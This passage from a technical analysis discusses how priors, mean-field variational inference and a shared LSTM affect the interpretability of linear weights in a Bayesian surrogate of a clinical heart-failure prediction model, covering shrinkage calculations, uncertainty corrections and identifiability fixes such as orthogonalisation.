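The penalty brings the weights closer to an even split for the first teacher, which is arguably an improvement because that teacher treats the two codes identically. For the second teacher, the penalty gives substantial weight to a diagnosis that the teacher never uses. It would be hard to tell the teachers apart from the penalized weights alone.

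### When one code covers several others

The penalty doesn't necessarily divide the weight evenly when there are more than two events. In the earlier example, patients take a drug if and only if they have one of three diagnoses that never occur together, so the data alone can't determine the weights. If every patient on the drug should have 1 added to their log-odds, the drug's weight plus the weight of any one diagnosis must equal 1. The sum of the squared weights is then smallest when the drug gets 0.75 and each diagnosis gets 0.25.

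Even a tiny penalty produces this split, whether the teacher uses the drug or the diagnoses. With ten diagnoses, the drug would get a weight of 0.91 and each diagnosis 0.09. The penalty is smaller when most of the weight is on the drug, because one weight there replaces ten on the diagnoses.

The division of weight therefore depends partly on how finely the coding system separates conditions. Li and colleagues' medication codes are broader than their diagnosis codes, so an L2 penalty would tend to move weight from diagnoses to drugs. This could be another reason asthma showed no link to heart failure.

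### How strong was the prior in the heart-failure study?

The effect of a prior depends on how much the data reveal about a weight. For an ordinary logistic student, a reasonable estimate compares two numbers. The first is the precision of the prior, $1/0.374^2 \approx 7.1$. The prior belongs to the ELBO loss, which has a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ in the training objective, so its effective precision is about 3.6. The second is the information in the data about the weight of an event with frequency $q$:

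$$I = n\,q(1-q)\,p(1-p)$$

With 473,394 training patients and a heart-failure rate $p$ of 8.3%, $I$ is about 357 for an event that 1% of patients have. The two losses each contribute half of this, so the factor of $\alpha$ doesn't reduce it. For two equally common events with correlation $r$, the prior shrinks the difference between their weights by

$$\frac{3.6}{I(1-r) + 3.6}$$

| Share of patients with each event | Information $I$ | Shrinkage at $r = 0$ | Shrinkage at $r = 0.6$ | Shrinkage at $r = 0.94$ |
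|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 357 | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 50% | 71% | 94% |

For events that occur in 1% of patients, the prior has very little effect at a correlation of 0.6, the cut-off in the appendix. Even at 0.94, the highest correlation in the study, it removes only about 14% of the difference. If the prior really were a standard Gaussian, it would remove about 2%, and these weights would be stable because of the large sample rather than the prior.

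The prior matters much more for rare events. If two codes each occur in 0.1% of patients and have a correlation of 0.94, the prior shrinks the difference between their weights by 62%, which is close to the result for $k = 0.1$ in the first table. An irrelevant code in such a pair would get a weight of about 0.29 for every 0.66 on the code that matters. If each code occurred in only 0.01% of patients, the two weights would be almost equal whatever the deep model did.

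These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The student is a plain logistic regression, the two events are uncorrelated with all others, and every patient has the same 8.3% risk. Most patients have a much lower risk, which reduces the information and makes the shrinkage stronger than the table shows.
- The training program counted the prior once for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 256 patients, about 1,850 batches in all. As Blundell and colleagues explain, the prior's cost must be spread over the batches, for example as an equal fraction in each. A program that added the full cost to the summed loss of every batch would make the prior about 1,850 times stronger. Li and colleagues don't describe how they scaled it.
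- The prior applies to weights on 0/1 inputs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that ridge weights depend on the units of the inputs, which is why people usually standardize them first. If the researchers had standardized the codes and kept the same prior, it would have shrunk the difference by about 0.2% at $r = 0.94$, for rare and common events alike.

The real student also differs from a logistic regression in that its weights feed into a Gaussian process, which can adjust how steeply the risk rises with the additive score. With a steeper rise, smaller weights can have the same effect on the prediction, which could offset part of the penalty. The table is therefore a rough guide to which events the prior is likely to have affected.

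### Simulations of clinical prediction models

Leeuwenberg and colleagues tested whether penalties and similar methods help when clinical inputs are correlated. They simulated new patients from the means and correlations of the 740 radiotherapy patients, then compared eight methods in eight settings. The models predicted dry mouth from seven inputs in two settings and from 19 in another two, and swallowing problems from 13 or 43 inputs in the other four. The two settings in each pair had the same outcome rate and achievable AUROC and differed only in correlation, with a median VIF of 5 or 7 in one and 43 in the other.

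For each setting, the researchers drew 100 training sets of 592 patients, fitted all eight methods to each, and tested the models on 10,000 new patients. None of the eight methods showed any effect on AUROC or calibration, but the weights were affected. They measured how far the weights were from their true values and how often two repetitions gave an input a weight with the same sign, counting weights between −0.01 and 0.01 as zero.

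| Method | How it works | Error in the weights | Effect of higher correlation on sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No penalty | Highest, and rose with correlation | Fell in all four pairs |
| Non-negative logistic regression | No negative weights for radiation doses | Second highest | Fell in all four pairs |
| Lasso | Penalizes absolute sizes and sets some weights to zero | Third highest | Fell in all four pairs |
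| Elastic net | Combines the lasso and ridge penalties | Low | Fell in two pairs, rose in two |
| Ridge | L2 penalty | Low | Fell in two pairs, rose in two |
| Principal-component regression | Replaces the inputs with a few uncorrelated combinations | Low | Fell in two pairs, no consistent effect in two |
| Linear autoencoder regression | Similar, but the combinations must also help to predict the outcome | Low | Fell in two pairs, no consistent effect in two |
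| Dropout | Leaves out random inputs at each training step | Low | Fell in two pairs, no consistent effect in two |

Sign agreement was worst overall for non-negative logistic regression, followed by lasso, ordinary logistic regression and elastic net. It was best for ridge, dropout and the two methods based on combinations. Leeuwenberg and colleagues recommend these four over methods such as lasso that select inputs, because an input that happens to be kept can seem more important than the one that was left out.

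Higher correlation made ridge weights more consistent in the two pairs with larger sets of inputs, and so with fewer outcomes per input. Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models*, a preprint of the study, attribute this to heavier penalties, which the tuning procedure selected because models with few outcomes per input overfit easily. A heavy penalty gives strongly correlated inputs similar weights, so the signs of those weights are the same each time. The published article gives the same explanation but mistakenly describes the smaller sets as having fewer outcomes per input, which its own table contradicts.

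Agreement between repetitions doesn't show that the signs are correct. A method that always gave every radiation dose a small positive weight would have perfect agreement for those inputs. The error measure compares the weights with the truth, but the researchers obtained their "true" weights by fitting a ridge regression to the real patients. Correlated inputs therefore tended to have similar true weights, which is when ridge regression works best. Its low error is good evidence that it reduces noise, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a deep model that used only one of two correlated codes.

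An earlier comparison has a similar limitation. In *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) simulated seven inputs, four of them correlated at 0.8 with one another. The true weights of those four were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so they all affected risk in the same direction. With only about 21 outcomes in each training set, ridge regression predicted better than lasso or ordinary logistic regression.

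| Method | Median AUROC | Typical error in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.094 |
| Lasso | 0.868 | 0.075 |
| Ridge | 0.872 | 0.065 |

Lasso kept all four correlated inputs in 30% of the datasets, compared with 64% for elastic net. When the researchers removed the correlation, lasso kept all four in 68%. A reader of a single lasso model would often wrongly conclude that at least one of the four was irrelevant.

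Pavlou and colleagues also analysed real data on 128 men with penile cancer, 25 of whom died within five years. Three of the nine inputs were protein biomarkers. In ordinary logistic regression, two of these had large and opposite weights, −0.58 for Mcm2 and 0.70 for Ki67-g95. Ridge regression changed them to −0.01 and 0.17. It shrank the weights of the three biomarkers by 70% to 98%, but those of the other six inputs by only 32% to 49%. We would expect this if the biomarkers are correlated, because their opposite weights lie mostly in a direction that the data determine poorly. The original weights may have been noise. But a weight near zero for Mcm2 doesn't show that the protein is irrelevant, since the penalty would also have shrunk a real contrast between Mcm2 and Ki67-g95.

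### Choosing the strength of the penalty

People usually choose $k$ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data with several values of $k$ and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. This is sensible for prediction but a poor guide to dividing the weight among correlated inputs, because very different divisions can predict almost equally well. Predictive performance is also a poor guide to scaling the inputs. Scaling can change how much the penalty shrinks each weight, yet Pavlou and colleagues compared two ways of scaling and found no substantial difference in predictive performance.

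*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It distinguishes between weights that change from one dataset to another and weights that swing up and down across physically similar inputs. Strong correlation between inputs can cause both. A ridge (L2) penalty suppresses the unstable directions, but the paper finds no fundamental reason to choose a particular penalty strength for interpreting the weights.

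*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) reports a comparable result in physics. It used descriptions of the local structure in a glassy material to predict how readily the material's particles move. A ridge penalty removed the large swings in weight between neighbouring inputs, but so many inputs kept a share of the weight that the solution was still hard to interpret. The paper also plots every weight against the strength of the penalty, in a diagram called a ridge trace. For a clinical surrogate, this plot would show which weights depend on the penalty's strength. If two codes have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 under a weak penalty and 0.5 and 0.4 under a slightly stronger one, neither pair safely describes the deep model.

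### Unique, stable and correct

In linear or logistic regression, an L2 penalty guarantees a unique solution, even if one input is an exact copy of another. Hastie notes that identical inputs get identical weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to Li and colleagues' student, because with the recurrent network and the Gaussian process, its loss can have several local minima. Training the same student from a different random start could therefore produce different weights, with or without the prior.

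Stability is easier to achieve, and researchers can test it by retraining the student on resampled patients. But a weight may be stable because of the prior, in which case it would change if they retrained the student with a larger $\tau$. In a dataset this size, the weights for common events would probably change little, while those for rare, strongly correlated codes could change a lot.

Dividing the weight correctly takes information that the penalty doesn't contain, such as how the deep model responds to one code without the other. Pavlou and colleagues consider bias in the weights a minor issue for prediction but an important one for investigating associations, which is what Li and colleagues were doing. A disease that doesn't affect BEHRT's predictions, but often accompanies one that does, could have a positive weight and a contextual ratio above 1, which are Li and colleagues' two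 conditions for an association. The prior would tend to give it a small positive weight, and patients with it would have a higher average contextual score because of the other disease.

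## Does a Bayesian student report how uncertain its weights are?

A Bayesian student gives each weight a distribution, and a wide distribution could show that correlation has left the weight undetermined. But the approximation that Li and colleagues used makes the distributions much too narrow when inputs are strongly correlated. For two events with a correlation of 0.94, it gives each weight a standard deviation about a third of the correct size. Li and colleagues also plot the uncertainty of the predictions but not of the weights, and a prediction can have little uncertainty even when the weights behind it are highly uncertain.

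### What the mean-field approximation leaves out

The posterior is a joint distribution over all the weights. For two codes that nearly always occur together, one weight can be high only if the other is low. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the plausible pairs form a long, thin, tilted ellipse.

Variational inference looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. Li and colleagues chose the mean-field family, which treats the weights as independent, so its ellipses can't tilt. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes an approximation for covering pairs of weights that the posterior nearly rules out. The best upright ellipse is therefore a small one that fits inside the posterior's tilted ellipse. Its width shows how far one weight could move if all the others stayed fixed, but someone reading a list of weights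 needs the wider range that allows for the others moving too.

### The size of the error

Suppose the posterior is normal with mean $\mu$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix. For a mean-field approximation with means $m_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-\mu)^\top\Lambda(m-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \Lambda_{jj}s_j^2 - \sum_j \ln s_j + \text{constant}$$

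The first term is smallest when $m = \mu$, so the approximation gets the means right. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_j$ to zero gives

$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{jj}}, \qquad \text{whereas the correct variance is } (\Lambda^{-1})_{jj}$$

For linear regression on two standardized inputs with correlation $r$, and a prior equivalent to an L2 penalty of strength $k$, the correct variance divided by the mean-field variance is

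$$\Lambda_{jj}\,(\Lambda^{-1})_{jj} = \frac{1}{1 - r^2/(1+k)^2}$$

When the prior is negligible, the ratio of the correct variance to the mean-field variance is the variance inflation factor (VIF). The mean-field variance is therefore the variance the weight would have if its input were uncorrelated with the others. At $r = 0.94$, the correct variance is 8.6 times the mean-field variance, and the correct standard deviation is 2.9 times the mean-field standard deviation.

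The table shows the standard deviations for 100 patients, a noise variance of 1 and a negligible prior.

| Quantity | Correct | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Difference between the weights | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The mean-field approximation treats the two weights as independent, so it gives their sum and difference the same variance. It understates the variance of the difference by a factor of $1/(1-r)$, about 17, and overstates the variance of the sum by a factor of $1+r$, or 1.94. If the fitted weights were 0.45 and −0.05, the mean-field 95% interval for the first would run from 0.25 to 0.65. This interval excludes zero, so the event seems to matter, but the correct interval runs from −0.12 to 1.02 and includes zero. Over many repetitions, the mean-field intervals would contain the true weight only about half the time.

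A similar calculation is possible for codes in the heart-failure study, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of the prior's strength (an ordinary logistic student, equal risk for all patients, and a prior counted once). The study's training objective adds one complication. It is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian fit in which every patient counts twice, once with the actual outcome and once with BEHRT's prediction. For two equally common codes with a correlation of 0.94, the standard deviations would be:

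| Share of patients with each code | Mean-field | Exact posterior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.037 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

The approximation is most accurate for the rarest codes, but only because their posterior is not far from the prior, which treats the weights as independent. Even the exact uncertainties may be too small, because they count each patient twice. That is reasonable if BEHRT's predictions are as informative as a second set of patients, but BEHRT learned from the same patients and may repeat their chance patterns.

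Li and colleagues counted a disease as an association only if its weight was positive. Suppose one code in a pair like this occurs in 1% of patients and has a weight of 0.1. The mean-field distribution gives that weight a 99.6% probability of being positive, while the exact posterior gives it 84%. Publishing the student's own distributions would therefore have made many uncertain weights look reliable.

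### What is known about mean-field approximations

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that a mean-field approximation to a normal posterior never overstates the variance of a weight, and understates the variance of at least one weight whenever any weights are correlated. It also understates the entropy, a measure of the joint distribution's overall spread.

These two errors can differ greatly in size. Margossian and Saul consider a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation $\varepsilon$. As the number of weights grows, each mean-field variance approaches $1-\varepsilon$ times the correct one, but the error in entropy per weight shrinks to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, each standard deviation would be about a third of the correct size. Similar correlations could arise among the weights of diagnoses treated with the same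 drug, because if the drug's weight is too high, the diagnoses' weights will all tend to be too low. The total error in entropy equals the divergence that training minimizes, so an approximation can be nearly perfect on its training objective and still have badly wrong variances.

The posterior of a logistic student is only approximately normal. Margossian and Saul also tested the mean-field approximation on five Bayesian models with non-normal posteriors. They compared it with 16,000 draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that samples from the posterior itself. The approximation overstated some individual variances, but it understated variance on average in every model.

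A different measure of closeness doesn't solve the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that if the weights are correlated, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three things: their variances, their precisions (the diagonal of $\Lambda$), or the overall volume of the distribution. Reversing the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the correct variance for each weight. But for two events with a correlation of 0.94, the approximation would overstate the variance of the sum of their weights by a factor of 17 and still understate the variance of the difference by a factor of 1.94.

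Changing coordinates can help more. *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization* (2025) tests this on a logistic regression with 20 observations and ten correlated inputs. The ordinary mean-field approximation substantially understates the posterior variance, but first rotating the axes towards the main directions of the posterior brings it much closer. For two equally common events, the rotated axes would be the sum and difference of the weights. These are independent in the normal posterior, so assuming independence adds no error.

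### Certain predictions from uncertain weights

Li and colleagues did measure the uncertainty of predictions. They drew 30 samples from each patient's predictive distribution and plotted the student's accuracy and calibration with 95% intervals across the samples. High-risk predictions were the most uncertain for both the student and BEHRT, and Li and colleagues took this similarity as support for using the student in place of BEHRT to study associations. However, their map of diseases shows each weight as a single point with no interval, and they don't report retraining the student to see whether the weights would change.

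Uncertainty about predictions is a poor guide to uncertainty about weights. In the pair of codes that each occur in 1% of patients, about 94% of people with one code also have the other. Under the exact posterior, the predicted risk for people with both codes depends on the sum of the two weights, which has a standard deviation of 0.038. For someone with only the first code, it depends on the first weight alone, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. Most patients' predictions can therefore be precise even when it is unclear how to divide the weight between the codes.

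The mean-field approximation reverses the order of these two cases, giving 0.053 for patients with both codes and 0.037 for patients with only the first. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show more generally that in Bayesian linear regression, if new cases resemble the training data, the variance of the mean-field predictions is on average at least as large as that of the exact predictions, even though the approximation underestimates the variances of the weights. With a negligible prior, the two averages are equal.

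The excess can be large when there are many inputs. In one experiment, Odgers and colleagues used 1,024 inputs that all carried the same signal. The exact posterior gave precise predictions, but the mean-field predictions were almost as uncertain as if the model had seen no data. Two small neural networks trained on the same data showed a similar pattern, with much wider intervals for the wider network.

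Odgers and colleagues suggest multiplying all the mean-field variances by a factor below 1, which brings predictions for typical cases closer to the exact ones. This would make the variances less reliable for interpreting the weights, because they are already too small.

Tests of predictive accuracy don't detect the problem either. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares the mean-field approximation with MCMC for penalized regression on prediction error and running time. In its simulations, the mean-field approximation was 7 to 30 times faster and had a mean squared error 3% to 90% higher. That trade-off may suit someone who only needs predictions, but these measures don't show whether the intervals for the weights are reliable.

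### Recovering the missing uncertainty

One remedy is to give the linear layer a full covariance matrix, so that its weights can be correlated in the posterior. With 1,898 events, this means storing about 1.8 million numbers instead of 3,796, which takes only about 7 megabytes. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls full covariance matrices practically prohibitive for realistic models, because memory grows with the square of the number of parameters. That is true of a whole neural network, but this layer is small enough to store one. According to *Least squares variational inference* (2025), the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of weights, rather than linearly as in the mean-field version. For this layer, that is roughly 7 billion operations, which a modern graphics processor can handle.

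*Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) keeps a full covariance matrix for the regression weights in a related model and assumes independence only elsewhere, partly to avoid understating uncertainty when inputs are correlated. In the heart-failure student, this design would still treat the linear weights as independent of the LSTM, although the LSTM receives the same events.

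Linear response is a correction that researchers can apply after a mean-field fit. It slightly changes the posterior to favour higher values of one weight, then calculates how far the fitted means of all the weights would move. If raising one weight lowers another, the two are negatively correlated. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015), in *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, give the corrected covariance matrix as

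$$\hat\Sigma = (I - VH)^{-1}V$$

Here $V$ is the mean-field covariance matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the expected log posterior with respect to the means. For a normal posterior, $V^{-1}$ is the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and $-H$ is its off-diagonal part, so the formula reduces to $\Lambda^{-1}$, the exact posterior covariance.

In a test of linear response on 100 simulated datasets, one of two inputs was correlated with another part of the model. The mean-field fit understated the uncertainty of that input's weight but not of the other's, and linear response corrected the error. The correction was less accurate for a variance parameter whose mean the mean-field fit had got wrong. *Fast Variational Bayes for Large Spatial Data* (2025) rules out linear response for some of its parameters for the same reason.

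The most demanding step is inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter. In the examples in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017), the whole procedure could still be more than ten times faster than MCMC. But it can't be added directly to the heart-failure student. *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective* (Giordano, Ingram and Broderick, 2023) explains that linear response needs an exact optimum of a known objective, whereas training with random draws, as in Li and colleagues' study, only gets near one. The paper's solution is to refit the model with one fixed set of draws, 30 by default. Li and colleagues could perhaps do this for the linear layer alone, with the rest of the student frozen, but the result would again ignore any trade-off between that layer and the LSTM.

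Bootstrap refits, which retrain the student on resampled patients, need less mathematics but more computing. If one code's weight rises whenever the other's falls, the refits will show it. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) proves that averaging the mean-field posteriors from many resamples recovers the correlations that each posterior lacks. About 30 refits were enough in the paper's two-parameter example, and five were often enough elsewhere.

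Fan and colleagues' method needs a correction when inputs are correlated. The variance of the averaged posterior is the mean-field variance plus the variance between refits, and they advise halving it when the model is correct. Halving works only if the two parts are equal, which is true only without correlation. At a correlation of 0.94, halving would make the standard deviation 25% too small. In their example, the correlation is 0.5 and the error would be only about 6%, which is hard to see on a graph. Using only the variance between refits avoids the problem.

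The bootstrap also remains valid when the true relationship isn't linear, whereas an exact posterior assumes that the student's form is correct. However, if the researchers retrain only the student, they treat BEHRT's predictions as fixed. To include BEHRT's own sampling error, they would have to retrain BEHRT on every resample too, which would take much more computation.

Training the student several times on the same patients with different random seeds is simpler still, and requires one training run per seed. It shows whether the weights depend on the starting values or the order of the batches, but it doesn't measure sampling error. A purely logistic student with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights, so if training converges, every seed will give the same weights, even if replacing a few patients would change them substantially.

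## Can the linear part be separated from a neural network that reads the same events?

The data alone can't separate the linear part from the neural network. In the heart-failure student model, the LSTM receives every event that the linear layer receives, so it can represent some or all of the same effects. The model can therefore make the same predictions with very different linear weights, even if no two events are correlated. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by adding a rule for dividing the effects between the two parts, but different rules give different weights.

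### The same predictions from different weights

Take a simplified student that adds its two scores to get the log-odds, $c \cdot x + h(x)$. Here $x$ is the multi-hot vector, $c$ is the list of weights and $h$ is the network's output. For any list of numbers $\delta$, one per event,

$$(c-\delta)\cdot x + \big[h(x) + \delta\cdot x\big] = c\cdot x + h(x)$$

If the network can add $\delta \cdot x$ to its output for any $\delta$, the linear weights can change by $-\delta$ without affecting any prediction. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) makes this argument about models that combine a regression with a deep network.

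Suppose a diuretic adds 0.4 to the log-odds, kidney disease adds 0.6, and having both adds a further 0.6. Here are two students that predict this:

| Codes in the record | Student A, linear part | Student A, network | Student B, linear part | Student B, network | Total for either student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diuretic only | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Kidney disease only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
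| Both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The diuretic's weight is 0.4 in student A and −0.2 in student B, so the weights make the drug look harmful in A and protective in B. When two codes are correlated, a few patients who have only one of them can help determine the weights. But no patient, real or invented, can help determine which of these students' weights is right, because both students give the same output for every possible record.

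Cramér's V and the VIF compare events with one another, so neither can show whether the linear part can be separated from the network. That can be checked with a condition from the theory of partially linear models, in which some inputs go to a linear part and the rest to a flexible part. *Adaptive Kernel Ridge Regression with Linear Structure* (2026) explains that separating the two parts usually requires the linear inputs to have some variation that the other inputs can't predict. The paper avoids the issue of split inputs by giving both parts the same ones, as the heart-failure student does. The condition fails completely in that student, at least for patients whose records fit within the LSTM's limit of 256 events, because the LSTM's input already contains every event.

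The general problem is called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define it in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* as collinearity between transformed inputs, which means that some combination of the model's parts cancels out, so adding it changes the parts but not their sum. Models that combine physical equations with neural networks have this problem too. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), the network can fit all the variation in the data whatever values the physical parameters have.

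A real LSTM can take over one event's weight just by registering that the code has appeared. Doing this exactly for all 1,898 events would be much harder, because the LSTM has to summarize the record in a few hundred numbers at most.

### What the Gaussian process changes

The heart-failure student passes its contextual score $u$ and additive score $a$ through a fitted surface $f(u,a)$ instead of adding them, so moving $\delta \cdot x$ from one score to the other usually changes the predictions a little. For a small shift, the LSTM can compensate by raising its score by

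$$\Delta u \approx \frac{\partial f/\partial a}{\partial f/\partial u}\;\delta\cdot x$$

The ratio of slopes varies from patient to patient, but the LSTM takes the whole record as input, so it could learn to vary the compensation roughly as needed. The Gaussian process makes the exchange harder to learn and less exact, but does not prevent it.

It also does not determine the overall sign of the weights. Li and colleagues' fitted surface depends only on distances between scores, so reversing the sign of every weight and mirroring the surface does not change the predictions or prior penalties. Two training runs could therefore produce opposite signs for every event. Their plot of risk against the additive score establishes the overall direction afterwards, but not the sign of any one weight. In student B, too, the log-odds rise with the additive score, yet the diuretic's weight is negative.

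### What settles the weights instead

Training does produce one set of weights, and the prior is one reason. Suppose an event should add $s$ to the log-odds, of which the linear layer supplies $c$ and the network $s-c$. The Gaussian prior charges $c^2/2\tau^2$ for the linear share. If the network's share costs $(s-c)^2/2\rho^2$, where a larger $\rho$ means a cheaper route, the total cost is lowest at

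$$c = s\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\rho^2}$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $\rho = \tau$, the linear weight is 0.4. If $\rho$ is twice $\tau$, it is 0.16. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so the amount of data has no effect on the split, whereas in a plain logistic student the data outweigh the prior for common events. The LSTM's share may also incur little penalty, since Li and colleagues describe a prior on its embeddings but not on its later layers, which could magnify small embeddings.

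The linear weight also depends on starting values and learning speed. In the additive student, both parts receive the same error signal for an event, so each moves in proportion to how fast it learns. Suppose the linear weight starts at −0.3, the network's share starts at 0.3, and the network learns nine times as fast. To reach a total of 0.8, the weight rises by only 0.08, to −0.22, and the network's share rises to 1.02. The prior would then slowly pull the weight upwards, but Li and colleagues stopped training once the loss had not improved for five epochs (passes through the data), possibly before this drift had finished.

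### Signs of the problem in the heart-failure study

In the published results, the contextual score separates patients with and without heart failure better than the additive score does. This could be because the LSTM captures most of the events' individual effects. But the LSTM also receives each patient's age, which the linear layer does not, and heart failure is far more common in old age. The contextual score would therefore probably separate patients better even if the linear layer captured every event's individual effect.

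The additive score's small influence at low contextual scores is also weak evidence, because a student model that only added the two scores would show the same pattern on a graph of probabilities. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.1% to 0.2%, which is barely visible on the graph, but raises a risk of 30% to 46%.

Compensation between the two parts could also explain why the weight and the contextual ratio disagree in direction for up to 36% of diseases. If the LSTM overestimates the risk of a disease, perhaps because similar codes have similar embeddings, a negative weight can correct the prediction while the ratio stays above 1. But correlated events, or the effect of a patient's other illnesses on the ratio, could produce the same pattern even if the student's two parts were perfectly separated.

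Retraining from different starting values would be more informative. Siems and colleagues did this 60 times on Californian house prices, using neural additive models, which have a small network for each input. The importance of strongly correlated inputs varied widely between runs. By contrast, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports very similar curves from four ways of fitting an additive model to a benchmark. But those models had no unrestricted network beside the additive part, so there was less room for disagreement.

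### Four rules, four weights

In the earlier example of the diuretic and kidney disease, suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients have neither code, 100 have only the diuretic, 100 have only kidney disease and 100 have both. Each rule below gives exactly one answer for the same predictions.

| Rule | Meaning of the diuretic's weight | Diuretic | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the network contribute only when both codes are present | Effect in patients without kidney disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |
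| Centre each event before multiplying them to form the interaction | Effect at the average rate of kidney disease | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Orthogonalise the network, or fit the linear part first by least squares | Best linear fit to the predictions for these patients | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Purify the interaction, counting all four combinations equally | Plain average of the effects with and without kidney disease | 0.70 | 0.90 |

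The rules can even give the weight different signs. If the diuretic lowered the log-odds by 0.1 in patients without kidney disease and the interaction stayed the same, its weight would be −0.10, 0.02, 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the rule.

### Orthogonalising the network

Orthogonalisation removes from the network's output everything that a weighted sum of the events could express. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, does this after training:

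1. Train the student as usual, and record the network's output $v$ for every patient.
2. Regress that output on the events, which gives $\alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top v$, where $X$ is the table of events with a column of ones for the constant.
3. Add $\alpha$ to the linear weights and subtract $X\alpha$ from the network's output.

The predictions don't change. The new weights are

$$c + \alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top(Xc + v)$$

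which is simply a linear regression of the student's total log-odds on the events. The original weights drop out, so students A and B both end up with 0.62 and 0.82. This also means that orthogonalisation leads straight back to the best linear fit of a non-linear model, with all its sensitivity to correlated events.

In Rügamer's simulations, the typical error in the weights without the correction was above 1.5 in most settings, as large as the average size of the true weights. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) describes a model of human movement whose interpretable part showed no effect for a motion sensor on the shin until the correction was applied. The correction mattered less in Rügamer's analysis of American flight delays, where it changed the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times but made little difference to most inputs.

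For the heart-failure student, the regression would use the log-odds that the Gaussian process outputs. It would need a table of about 3.6 million numbers and at most about 1.7 trillion multiplications, which is easy for a modern graphics processor. If the linear weights are penalized, Rügamer advises including the same penalty in the regression, because otherwise the correction moves too much out of the network.

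Rügamer, Kolb and Klein's earlier method orthogonalises the network's features at every training step. *deepregression* (2021) implements it in R, and *findr* (2026) uses a similar projection for credit-risk models. The method would fail with Li and colleagues' settings because each batch has 256 patients but there are 1,898 events. A weighted sum of that many events can match almost any set of outputs for the batch, so the projection would remove nearly everything the network contributes. Even with few inputs, the method can hurt predictions. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, its mean squared error was 113 to 115, compared with 119 for a model with no network and 6 to 14 for orthogonalising after training.

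Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that orthogonalisation changes what the parts mean, because it attributes to the linear inputs everything they share with the network, including effects of the network's other inputs. This would be a serious problem for age, which the linear layer doesn't receive. The regression would assign part of age's effect to events that are common in older people, so a code for cataracts could get a large weight for that reason alone. Adding age to the linear inputs would remove much of this distortion.

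Their alternative aims to recover the direct effect of each model component by training the network on one subset of the data, then refitting its last layer together with the linear inputs on another subset, using a ridge penalty. In their simulations with images, this method needed more data as the correlation between the image and the linear input rose. It never recovered the direct effect when the image encoded that input perfectly, as the LSTM's input does for every event.

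### Moving main effects out of interactions

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, count only the variation that no single input can explain as an interaction. Their algorithm takes the average of each row and column in a table of interaction effects, moves it into the corresponding single-event effect, and repeats until every average is zero.

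In student A, the interaction table contains 0.6 for patients with both codes and 0 elsewhere. If all four combinations count equally, the row for patients on the diuretic averages 0.3. Moving this average into the diuretic's weight raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. The columns then average −0.15 for patients without kidney disease and 0.15 for patients with it, and moving these averages out of the table raises the weight of kidney disease by 0.3. Each cell then holds a pure interaction of 0.15 or −0.15. Starting from student B gives the same result.

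If each combination instead counts in proportion to its number of patients, the weights for these two events are 0.62 and 0.82, the same as with orthogonalisation. With more than two correlated events, the methods can differ, because purification removes from a pair's table only the effects of the two events in that pair. Centring each input is a common shortcut, but it is safe only when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses centring and acknowledges that this assumes no correlation.

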